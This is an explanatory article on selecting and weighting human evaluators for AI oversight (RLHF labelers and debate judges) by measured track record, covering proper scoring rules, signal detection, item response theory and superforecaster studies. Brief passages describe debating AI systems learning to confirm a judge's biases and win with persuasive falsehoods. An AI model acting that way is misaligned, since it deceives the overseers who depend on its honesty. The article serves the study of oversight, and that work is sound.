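# Selecting and weighting human evaluators by measured track record in AI oversight

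## What does it mean to choose AI's human judges by their record?

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system says or does in order to train it, correct it or decide whether to rely on it. Human evaluators do much of this work by judging whether a system's claim or output is correct. They are sometimes fooled. An organisation could build a track record for each evaluator by comparing their past judgements with answers it knows to be correct, then rely more heavily on those who have been right more often. This can help only if some evaluators stay better than others over time, and if a track record short enough to be practical can show who they are.

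*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a question about US policy toward supersonic aviation in the 1970s. One AI model argues, correctly, that the policy restricted a market that already existed. A second copy of the same model argues, incorrectly, that the policy focused on exploratory research. If three people read the exchange and two of them believe the false answer, someone has to decide whose verdict counts.

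Carro and colleagues compared settling such a split by majority vote, by a vote weighted by how confident each person claimed to be, and by discussion among the judges. The confidence-weighted vote did best for human judges. None of these methods could use a judge's past accuracy, because each participant read a single debate and so had no earlier verdicts to score. The closest the team came to using a record was to admit only people with a 95 percent approval rate on Prolific, the platform for paid research participants where they recruited. That rate reflects whether earlier clients accepted a person's work, which is different from whether the person can spot a bad argument.

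Evaluators often disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its paid crowdworkers on about 320 pairs of AI responses. The two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### Why AI systems depend on human verdicts

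Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of turning such choices into training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labelers first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a labeler would prefer, and they tuned the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training the reward model r means making this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

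−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability, and the subscript w marks the response the labeler preferred. The expression doesn't identify the labeler, so a preference based on careful checking counts the same as one caused by fatigue or a clever turn of phrase. About 40 contractors produced the data, including rankings for some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model then applied their judging habits to every response it graded.

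Human judges can miss elementary errors. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. One of the models trained on these preferences later scored a fluent account of US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, much higher than a plain admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both responses as a test, and they suspect that the unfamiliar style contributed to the failure. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other sources of systematic human error in training signals, including limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and moral blind spots. Researchers at AISI wrote in 2026 that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training but "strikingly under-examined".

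Debate is a proposal for helping evaluators who could not check an answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less informed person, the judge, decides which gave the most true and useful information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the point about passports, not think of it. Proponents hope that when both systems argue skillfully, the most convincing argument will be the honest one, because an opponent can expose a lie.

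The usual comparison condition is consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the adviser has a 50 percent chance of arguing for the correct answer. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing expert. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where a model presents an answer and a person approves or rejects it.

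### The superjudge proposal

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, were among the first to ask what debate requires of its human judges. They drew on the example of superforecasters, amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified as among the most accurate at predicting world events. They suggested that a similar research programme might "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, people who judge well enough for debate to reliably produce honest AI systems.

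The case for seeking exceptional judges rather than adequate ones rests on the expectation that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. Biased judges who are willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out will reach better answers than they could alone. But if a judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters will be rewarded for confirming it, and training will make them better at it because they learn whatever wins. This suggests that debate would work with judges above some level of ability and fail with judges below it. If that is right, the choice of judges matters much more than a few points of accuracy, since the same training procedure could push a system toward honesty under one panel and toward persuasive falsehood under another.

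Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and name two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility is a bigger problem for selecting judges, because it would mean that people can be sufficient judges of particular questions but nobody is a superjudge in general.

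Their paper leaves the main points as questions for experiment: how well people judge without preparation, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can acquire it by training. They suggest several possible filters for finding good judges, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or recognised experts. They would prefer a filter that needs no independent source of truth, since debate is meant to handle questions for which none exists. But an experimenter needs to know the right answers to test whether a filter works, so they propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. This approach is useful only if skill on those questions carries over to questions without known answers. They are cautiously hopeful, because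 the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer even though expert knowledge often does not.

A judge's track record also depends on how well the debaters lie and on the format of the debate. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice, so catching them shows little about how a judge would do against an AI system trained to win. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell found that even the layperson who sat in on the debate mistook the lying expert for the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had too little contact with the judge to notice. In a second trial, on a different question, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate got it right. Scores from the first trial alone would have reflected a fault in the procedure rather than the judges'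 ability.

### Selection, weighting and training

Irving and Askell expected that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions. They wrote that at that scale it might be necessary to determine who judges better and give those people "more weight or a more supervisory role". This suggestion covers different policies that are easily confused.

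Selection means using only the evaluators with the best records, while weighting means using all of them but counting those with better records more. Suppose three evaluators are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time on two-option questions, and that they err independently. A majority vote among them is right about 79 percent of the time, while following the best one alone is right 90 percent of the time, so here the other two votes reduce accuracy. But this gain depends on correctly identifying the best evaluator. An organisation that misreads the records and follows one of the weaker two is right only 60 percent of the time, well below the majority vote. Weighting is more cautious, because a moderate error about who is best does less harm when every evaluator's judgment still counts.

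Without a weighting policy, the evaluators who do the most work have the most influence over the model. Bai and colleagues counted every comparison in their data equally, and roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the material. There is no particular reason to think that faster workers have better judgement.

Unlike selection, training changes the evaluators rather than who is on the panel. It also needs track records, because the obvious way to check whether it worked is to compare scores from before and after. Organisations tend to combine the two, training recruits and then dropping those who fail the final test. The resulting panel may well be better than the original applicants, but its average score cannot show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from dropping people. If training accounts for most of it, an organisation can have as many good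 evaluators as it is willing to train, whereas selection is limited by how many it can find.

### Which verdicts can be scored

A track record requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the evaluator being scored, or at least a reasonable stand-in for that answer. There is a correct answer to whether a stated drug dose is safe, but not to whether a chatbot should sound cheerful or formal. Much of the data used to train AI systems mixes both kinds of question, and *Users as Annotators* (2025), a study of preference data collected from ordinary users, notes that ground truth often does not exist for preferences.

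*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts these cases by the role that annotators, the people who label training data, are supposed to play. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers and should answer as the designers would if they had the time. Under the evidence model, annotators supply information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what some community believes. Under the authority model, annotators have the standing to settle a question because they are a representative sample of the public.

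Accuracy means different things in these roles. For evidence about facts, a track record shows how often a judge has been right. For evidence about a community's views, some people may be good at sensing what others think, and one could score them against a survey. Alternatively, the annotators may be a sample of the community, in which case each honest answer is a data point and cannot be mistaken. Under extension, a score can only measure resemblance to the designers, and a top scorer will reproduce the designers' errors as faithfully as their insights. Under authority, scoring does harm, because removing the people who disagree destroys the representativeness that gave the panel its standing.

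Irving and Askell think the right answer to a question about a person's values can be understood as the answer that person would give after unlimited reflection, with full knowledge and without bias, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On that view, a judge can be right or wrong about a moral question. Irving and Askell admit, however, that the concept may not be well defined for actual people. Nobody can score a judge against an answer that no one has yet reached, so the practical conclusion for record-keeping is much the same as Coyne's.

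The harder problem is that a single verdict often contains both kinds of judgement. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a question of democratic legitimacy. Coyne proposes splitting the annotator's task into separate dimensions and treating each according to its nature. Even "helpfulness" can be divided into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An organisation that did this could score its evaluators on correctness and leave matters of taste unscored. The process would be more complicated, and the organisation would still have to decide how much correctness should count against everything else.

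### How developers choose evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic chose evaluators in nearly opposite ways in 2022. OpenAI screened for agreement with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often the results matched their own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, looking for a score of 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively. Coyne classes this as extension, and the OpenAI team acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences".

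It is unclear whether the screening improved anything. The team also hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers without a screening test. They agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for the screened labelers. This gives no sign that choosing labelers for their similarity to the researchers made them more consistent, but the comparison was not designed to test the screening, and people can agree and all be wrong.

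Anthropic decided not to filter crowdworkers by agreement. Bai and colleagues conjectured that crowdworkers who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses, so they spot-checked writing, which was easier to assess. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully vetted one. Coyne reads this approach as an evidence model in which good writing is the credential. The conjecture is plausible, but the crowdworkers' 63 percent agreement with researchers, which Bai and colleagues call poor, does little to support it. There is some support for relying on a large dataset, because the largest model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if some individual errors cancel out.

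Later accounts mostly describe entrance tests. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the developers chose from 70 applicants by their consistency with gold-standard evaluations, the clarity of their justifications and their awareness of the subject. Recruits then rated and ranked 100 expert-labelled examples, and only those whose agreement met a threshold moved on to live work. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, also tested annotators against reference answers. Where the two differed, a supervisor read the annotator's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was, which helped separate defensible minority views from blunders in a way that a score alone could not.

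*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark built from everyday value dilemmas, had stricter requirements. Annotators needed a master's degree, a mark of at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75 with expert labels on 50 samples. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to agreement on 87.5 percent of items. This standard is demanding, but it measures conformity with the experts. To the extent that the labels express a view about what someone ought to do, the test treats the experts' values as correct answers.

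Less information is available about the largest developers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what model developers disclose, found that Meta had described a multi-step assessment for the people who labelled data for its Llama 2 model. The assessment covered reading, writing and alignment with Meta's quality criteria and guidelines on sensitive topics. The survey could not establish whether the labellers who supplied preference judgements took these tests, and it found no related information in Meta's follow-up work.

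An entrance examination selects evaluators on a very short record, and a person who barely passed then counts as much as one who made no mistakes. Scoring can continue after hiring through gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into ordinary work. *Users as Annotators* lists these among the established quality checks, alongside measures of agreement between annotators. It also lists two common responses to poor results, retraining the annotators and discarding the bad data, but neither gives better annotators more weight.

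Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires that these systems let overseers understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust their output too readily, and override them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. None of these provisions sets a test, an error rate or a minimum accuracy for the overseers, although Article 15 requires providers to declare the accuracy of the AI system itself.

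## How is an evaluator's judgement scored?

Entrance tests for annotators mostly measure how often a candidate's answers match a reference. Percentage correct is easy to compute and explain, but it can give very different evaluators the same score. Suppose two people each judge 100 claims and get 80 right, but one is 60 percent sure of every verdict and the other is 99 percent sure. The second person's 20 mistakes are more dangerous, because an organisation is more likely to act on a confident verdict without checking it. The two people may also have faced questions of different difficulty. If most of the claims were true, someone who approved them all without reading them could have scored higher than both.

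### Scores for stated probabilities

To take account of confidence, an organisation can ask evaluators how probable it is that a claim is true, and score their answers with a carefully chosen rule. Suppose evaluators earn as many points as the probability they gave to the correct answer. Someone who thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true and says so expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points, but would expect 0.8 points by claiming to be certain. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against this kind of linear score, which looks natural but gives people a reason to exaggerate.

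A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, because evaluators do best by approving the claims they think are probably true, but an approval scores the same whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure.

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes/no claim it equals 2(p − o)², where p is the stated probability that the claim is true and o is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect judgement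 scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 2, so lower is better. (Many later writers leave out the factor of 2.)

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the correct answer, so higher is better. In base 2, certainty in the correct answer scores 0, a 50 percent probability scores −1, and the score has no lower limit.

Both rules make honesty the best policy, and the proof for a yes/no claim is short. Let q be the probability that an evaluator really believes and p the probability they report. Their expected Brier score is

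q · 2(1 − p)² + (1 − q) · 2p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so any misreport makes the expected score worse. For the logarithmic score, the expected value and its slope are

L(p) = q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

dL/dp = (q − p) / [p(1 − p) ln 2]

The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score has a single peak at p = q.

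The table gives the expected scores of an evaluator who believes a claim at 80 percent, depending on what they report.

| Reported probability | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.32 |
| 95% | −0.92 | 0.37 |
| 99% | −1.34 | 0.39 |

Under both rules, 80 percent is the best report, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise other reports. Under the Brier score, claiming 99 percent is better than claiming to have no idea, but under the logarithmic score it is worse. Gneiting and Raftery review a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that helps explain the difference. Scoring someone with a proper rule amounts to grading them on many accept-or-reject decisions, each with its own threshold of confidence. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts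 far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 100 percent. The logarithmic score therefore seems better suited to oversight in which approval should require near-certainty.

A drawback of the logarithmic score is that one mistake can outweigh a long record. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the score falls to minus infinity if someone gives the correct answer a probability of zero, whereas the Brier score is bounded. An organisation could limit reports to between 1 and 99 percent, which makes the worst possible base-2 score about −6.6. It can also multiply all scores by a positive constant or add a constant without affecting the incentive to be honest. For instance, adding 1 to the base-2 score gives a report of 50 percent a more intuitive score of zero.

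### The rule for debate judges

The 2023 study from New York University (NYU), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored its judges with a version of the logarithmic rule:

S = log₂(p*) − 0.05t

Here p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. The penalty does not depend on the reported probability, so the rule remains strictly proper. Before committing to a probability, judges saw a chart of the score they would get if each answer were correct. The researchers ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour, regardless of score. Judges therefore could not earn more money by exaggerating their confidence, as they might with a prize for first place.

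The penalty was meant to make judges stop once another round was unlikely to teach them much. The researchers chose 0.05 because a judge who is 90 percent confident gains from continuing if the next round raises that confidence by only about two points. But a judge at 50 percent has to expect the next round to move them by about 13 points in either direction to justify the penalty. This may be a poor incentive early in a debate, when judges know least. Judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, though the researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged them from continuing.

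A judge who said 50 percent at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between humans, which is only a little better. They averaged −1.16 with a single AI consultant, −1.20 in debates between AI systems and −1.24 with a single human consultant. In those three conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by saying 50 percent and stopping, even though judges picked the right answer in at least 74 percent of cases.

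The length penalty explains only part of this. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty lowered the average score by at most about 0.20 per session. Without it, the average would still have been about −1.04 or lower. Judges who were right 74 percent of the time and always reported 74 percent confidence would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The remaining gap comes from confidence in wrong answers. A single mistake at 99 percent confidence loses 6.6 points, so a handful of these among 96 consultancies could account for the gap even if most judges were not reckless.

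### Calibration and telling true from false

An evaluator is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70 percent of the verdicts they give with 70 percent confidence are correct. The NYU team measured miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sorted judgements into confidence bands ten percentage points wide and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of judgements in each. For final verdicts, the error was 0.11 in human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other conditions. Judges were overconfident in the 90 to 100 percent band in every condition. Below 90 percent, they tended to be underconfident in human debates but overconfident in human consultancies.

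Good calibration does not show that someone can tell true claims from false ones. When the NYU team counted the probabilities judges gave at every turn, not only at the end, debates between AI systems had the lowest calibration error, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50 and 60 percent, where it is easy to be calibrated. Brier noticed the same problem with rain forecasts. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will not help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. The most useful forecasts are close to 0 or 100 percent, if the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

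Imagine a set of claims of which half are true. Ana says 50 percent for every claim. Ben says 60 percent for each true claim and 40 percent for each false one. Ana is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing. Ben is badly calibrated, since he is always right when he claims to be 60 percent sure, but he separates true from false without error. The Brier score combines the two qualities and prefers Ben, by 0.32 to 0.50. The calculation can be split up, using half the Brier score for simplicity:

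average of (p − o)² = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that turned out true. Resolution measures how far those shares are from b, the share of all claims that were true. Ana's figures are 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and Ben's are 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16.

Resolution is more valuable than calibration for choosing evaluators. Once an organisation has seen enough of Ben's verdicts, it can treat his 60 percent as near-certainty, which makes his judgements almost perfect. It cannot correct Ana's judgements in this way. Brier drew a similar lesson from 85 rain forecasts, in which the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but the forecaster's scale needed adjusting.

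### When errors are rare

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these events.

Scoring evaluators by percentage correct can rank someone who catches most errors below someone who approves everything without checking. Suppose 2 percent of an AI system's claims are false. An evaluator who approves everything is right 98 percent of the time but catches no errors. A second evaluator flags 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, this evaluator catches 18 of the 20 errors and raises 49 false alarms, which gives 949 correct verdicts, or 94.9 percent.

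Asking for probabilities does not solve the problem by itself. Someone who says 98 percent for every claim is calibrated and averages −0.14 on the logarithmic score, which looks superb next to the NYU judges. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecaster with a simple reference strategy:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting 30 percent every time, the rate at which it rained, would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's skill was therefore 0.55, on a scale where repeating the base rate earns zero. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for yes/no events the benefit of misreporting under the Brier skill score fades as the number of forecasts grows.

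Signal detection theory offers a more direct way to score the search for errors. The hit rate H is the share of false claims that an evaluator flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of true claims that the same evaluator flags. (Definitions vary with the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.) The theory assumes that each claim gives the evaluator some impression of wrongness, and that they flag it when the impression passes a threshold. From the two rates it derives two measures:

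d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone separates false claims from true ones, and is zero for a person who cannot tell them apart. Bias, c, is negative for people who flag readily and positive for those reluctant to flag.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through an example with a hit rate of 93 percent and a false alarm rate of 31 percent, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a bias (c) of −0.5. An evaluator with these rates would flag 93 percent of false claims and 31 percent of true ones. A second, more reluctant evaluator, with the same sensitivity but a c of +0.5, would flag 69 percent of false claims and 7 percent of true ones. If half of all claims are false, both evaluators are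 right 81 percent of the time. If only 2 percent are false, the first is right 70 percent of the time and the second 93 percent, although they are equally good at telling true from false.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the stakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formula to people who check AI-assisted work. An evaluator should flag a claim when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from a false claim as from a true one, where

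β = [P(true) / P(false)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If 2 percent of claims are false and a missed error matters as much as a false alarm, β is 49. An evaluator with a d′ of 2 who follows this rule is right 98.2 percent of the time, the highest rate possible at that sensitivity, but catches only 17 percent of the errors. Choosing evaluators by percentage correct would therefore favour people who miss five errors in six. If a missed error matters 49 times as much as a false alarm, β falls to 1, and the same person should catch 84 percent of errors while flagging 16 percent of true claims.

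If evaluators were scored only on the errors they catch, someone who flags everything would get a perfect score. Peh and colleagues recommend mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and scoring evaluators on both.

Separating sensitivity from bias also helps an organisation choose a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in bias, and that this finding has led to remedies that would not work if the cause were declining sensitivity. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used the same distinction to check a course on spotting AI-generated images. The training session showed analysts 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might just have learned to answer "AI" more often. But their d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in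 bias was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that they got better at telling the images apart.

Bias can affect d′ unless the impressions made by true and false claims both follow normal curves with the same spread. Evaluators who give probabilities or ratings can instead be scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the chance that an evaluator finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

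d′ is also hard to estimate when a test contains few errors. A set of 100 gold questions with a 2 percent error rate contains two errors, so the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and d′ is infinite at either extreme. A common correction adds half a point to the count of hits and one to the number of errors, and adjusts false alarms in the same way. But this can give misleading scores when the numbers of true and false claims are unequal. An evaluator who approves all 1,000 claims in the earlier example would receive a d′ of about 1.3 despite showing no ability to tell true claims from false ones. A test with equal numbers of each avoids this problem, although evaluators who notice that errors are common may flag claims more readily than they do in ordinary work.

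### Comparing people who judged different questions

Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of cases. Evaluators in live work rarely see the same set. If an organisation assigns questions at random, differences in difficulty tend to even out over a long record. But if evaluators choose their own questions, or if specialists receive the hard ones, a raw average can rank the best evaluator near the bottom.

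The simplest adjustment is to standardise scores within each question, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread. A logarithmic score of −1.2 is then good on a question where the average was −2 and poor where it was −0.3. This requires several people to answer each question, and the result depends on who they were, so an able person compared only with other able people will look ordinary. Dividing by the spread can also weaken the incentive to be honest, because the spread may differ depending on whether the claim proves true or false. Subtracting the average of the other evaluators' scores does not weaken it.

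A hierarchical model estimates the people and the questions together. In a simple version, the score of evaluator i on question j is

s_ij = μ + u_i + v_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall average, u_i is the evaluator's skill, v_j is how easy the question is, and e_ij is chance. The model treats the skills as draws from a common distribution, so it pulls the estimates for people with short records towards the average. If the variance due to chance is ten times the variance in skill, an evaluator with ten judgements gets credit for about half of their apparent advantage. This protects an organisation from promoting someone after a lucky week. The NYU team used a related model for right and wrong verdicts, with terms for each judge's general skill and for their skill in each condition. Human debate still came out ahead of human consultancy after this adjustment for who had judged what, though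 only narrowly by the usual statistical standard (p = 0.049).

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also allows some questions to reveal more about ability than others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) credits the two-parameter version to Birnbaum in 1968:

P(evaluator j is correct on question i) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a_i(θ_j − b_i)])

The evaluator's ability is θ_j. The question's difficulty, b_i, is the ability at which someone has an even chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a_i, determines how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. Suppose two evaluators have abilities of 0 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 2, their chances of success are 50 and 88 percent. If it is 0.5, their chances are 50 and 62 percent, so their answers are much weaker evidence of who is better. Setting the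 discrimination to 1 for every question gives the simpler Rasch model. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies item response theory to AI systems that grade students' answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that such models can also account for each rater's severity.

The two-parameter formula needs a change for many oversight tasks, because it implies that a hopeless evaluator is almost never right. On a question with two options, guessing succeeds half the time. A three-parameter version adds this floor, g:

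P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Peh and colleagues show that the floor multiplies the information an answer gives about ability by 1 − g/P, where g is the floor and P is the person's chance of answering correctly. For someone with an 80 percent chance of being right on a two-option question, that leaves 37.5 percent of the information. They also point out that evaluators who are allowed to use an AI assistant can submit its answer, which makes the floor the assistant's success rate. A test on which the assistant does well may therefore reveal very little about the person.

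None of these models can compare evaluators whose records have no connection. If one group judges only medical claims and another judges only legal ones, with no shared questions or people, the first group's higher scores could reflect greater skill or easier material. Giving both groups a few of the same gold questions would link them. The usual models also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Several questions about the same story can violate this assumption, since an evaluator who misunderstands the story may get all of them wrong. Models with a single θ also assume that ability lies on one scale. If some evaluators are better at chemistry and others at law, their ranking will depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

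## Is forecasting skill a lasting trait, and how is it found?

Evaluators' scores measure only their past judgements. If chance produced most of the differences between scores, this year's top scorers will be close to average next year, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Much of the best evidence on how far this happens comes from tournaments in which people forecast world events, not from AI oversight.

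### The top 2 percent

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It recruited members of the public through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and paid them a flat fee regardless of accuracy.

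*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project chose its "superforecasters". In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to 12 conditions that differed in training and in contact with other forecasters. After the year's 85 questions closed, they selected the five best performers from each condition and put these 60 people in five teams of 12 for the second year. The researchers describe the group as the top 2 percent, though 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3 percent. Because people competed only against others in their own condition, an untrained person working alone could qualify without beating members of trained teams.

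The superforecasters outperformed every other group by a wide margin in the second year. Much of their advantage came from better resolution, although they were also better calibrated. The table gives that year's average Brier scores (lower is better) for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
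| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

### Did the superforecasters regress to the mean?

In 2014 Mellers and colleagues reported "no evidence of Year 2 regression to the mean". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) stated that superforecasters had not regressed to the mean for two years in a row. Irving and Askell repeated the claim when they proposed a search for superjudges. But *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo's 2019 post for the research group AI Impacts, reports some regression. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters'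 accuracy in one year and their accuracy in the next was 0.65. Kokotajlo takes both figures from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's popular book on the project.

The two accounts are compatible, because a group's average can hold up while some of its members drop out of the top rank. But a correlation of 0.65 implies a good deal of regression if nothing else changes. When scores in two years have a correlation of r, and leads over the average are in standard deviations,

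expected lead in year two = r × lead in year one

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2 percent score on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, they should average about 1.6 above it the next year, and only about 27 percent should still be in the top 2 percent. The reported 70 percent is far higher, so either the project set an easier standard for keeping the title, or something made these people better after they were selected.

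Every superforecaster joined an elite team, so the 2014 comparison has no group of equally successful people who carried on as before. It shows that the superforecasters' performance did not fall back after they received new colleagues and a flattering title, but luck may still have played a part in the first year's ranking. Some regression to the mean probably occurred, and improvement in the elite teams hid it. An organisation that picks its best evaluators and changes nothing else should expect them to lose part of their lead.

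### Selection, training, teamwork and effort

Random assignment gives a clean estimate of how training and teamwork affected unselected forecasters. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each year of the tournament. Teamwork had a larger effect. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more were also more accurate.

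In the middle two weeks of a question, superforecasters scored 0.20 better than untrained individuals. Trained teams of forecasters who had not been specially selected closed 0.11 of that gap, or more than half. The remaining 0.09 combines the superforecasters' prior ability with the benefits of able teammates and harder work.

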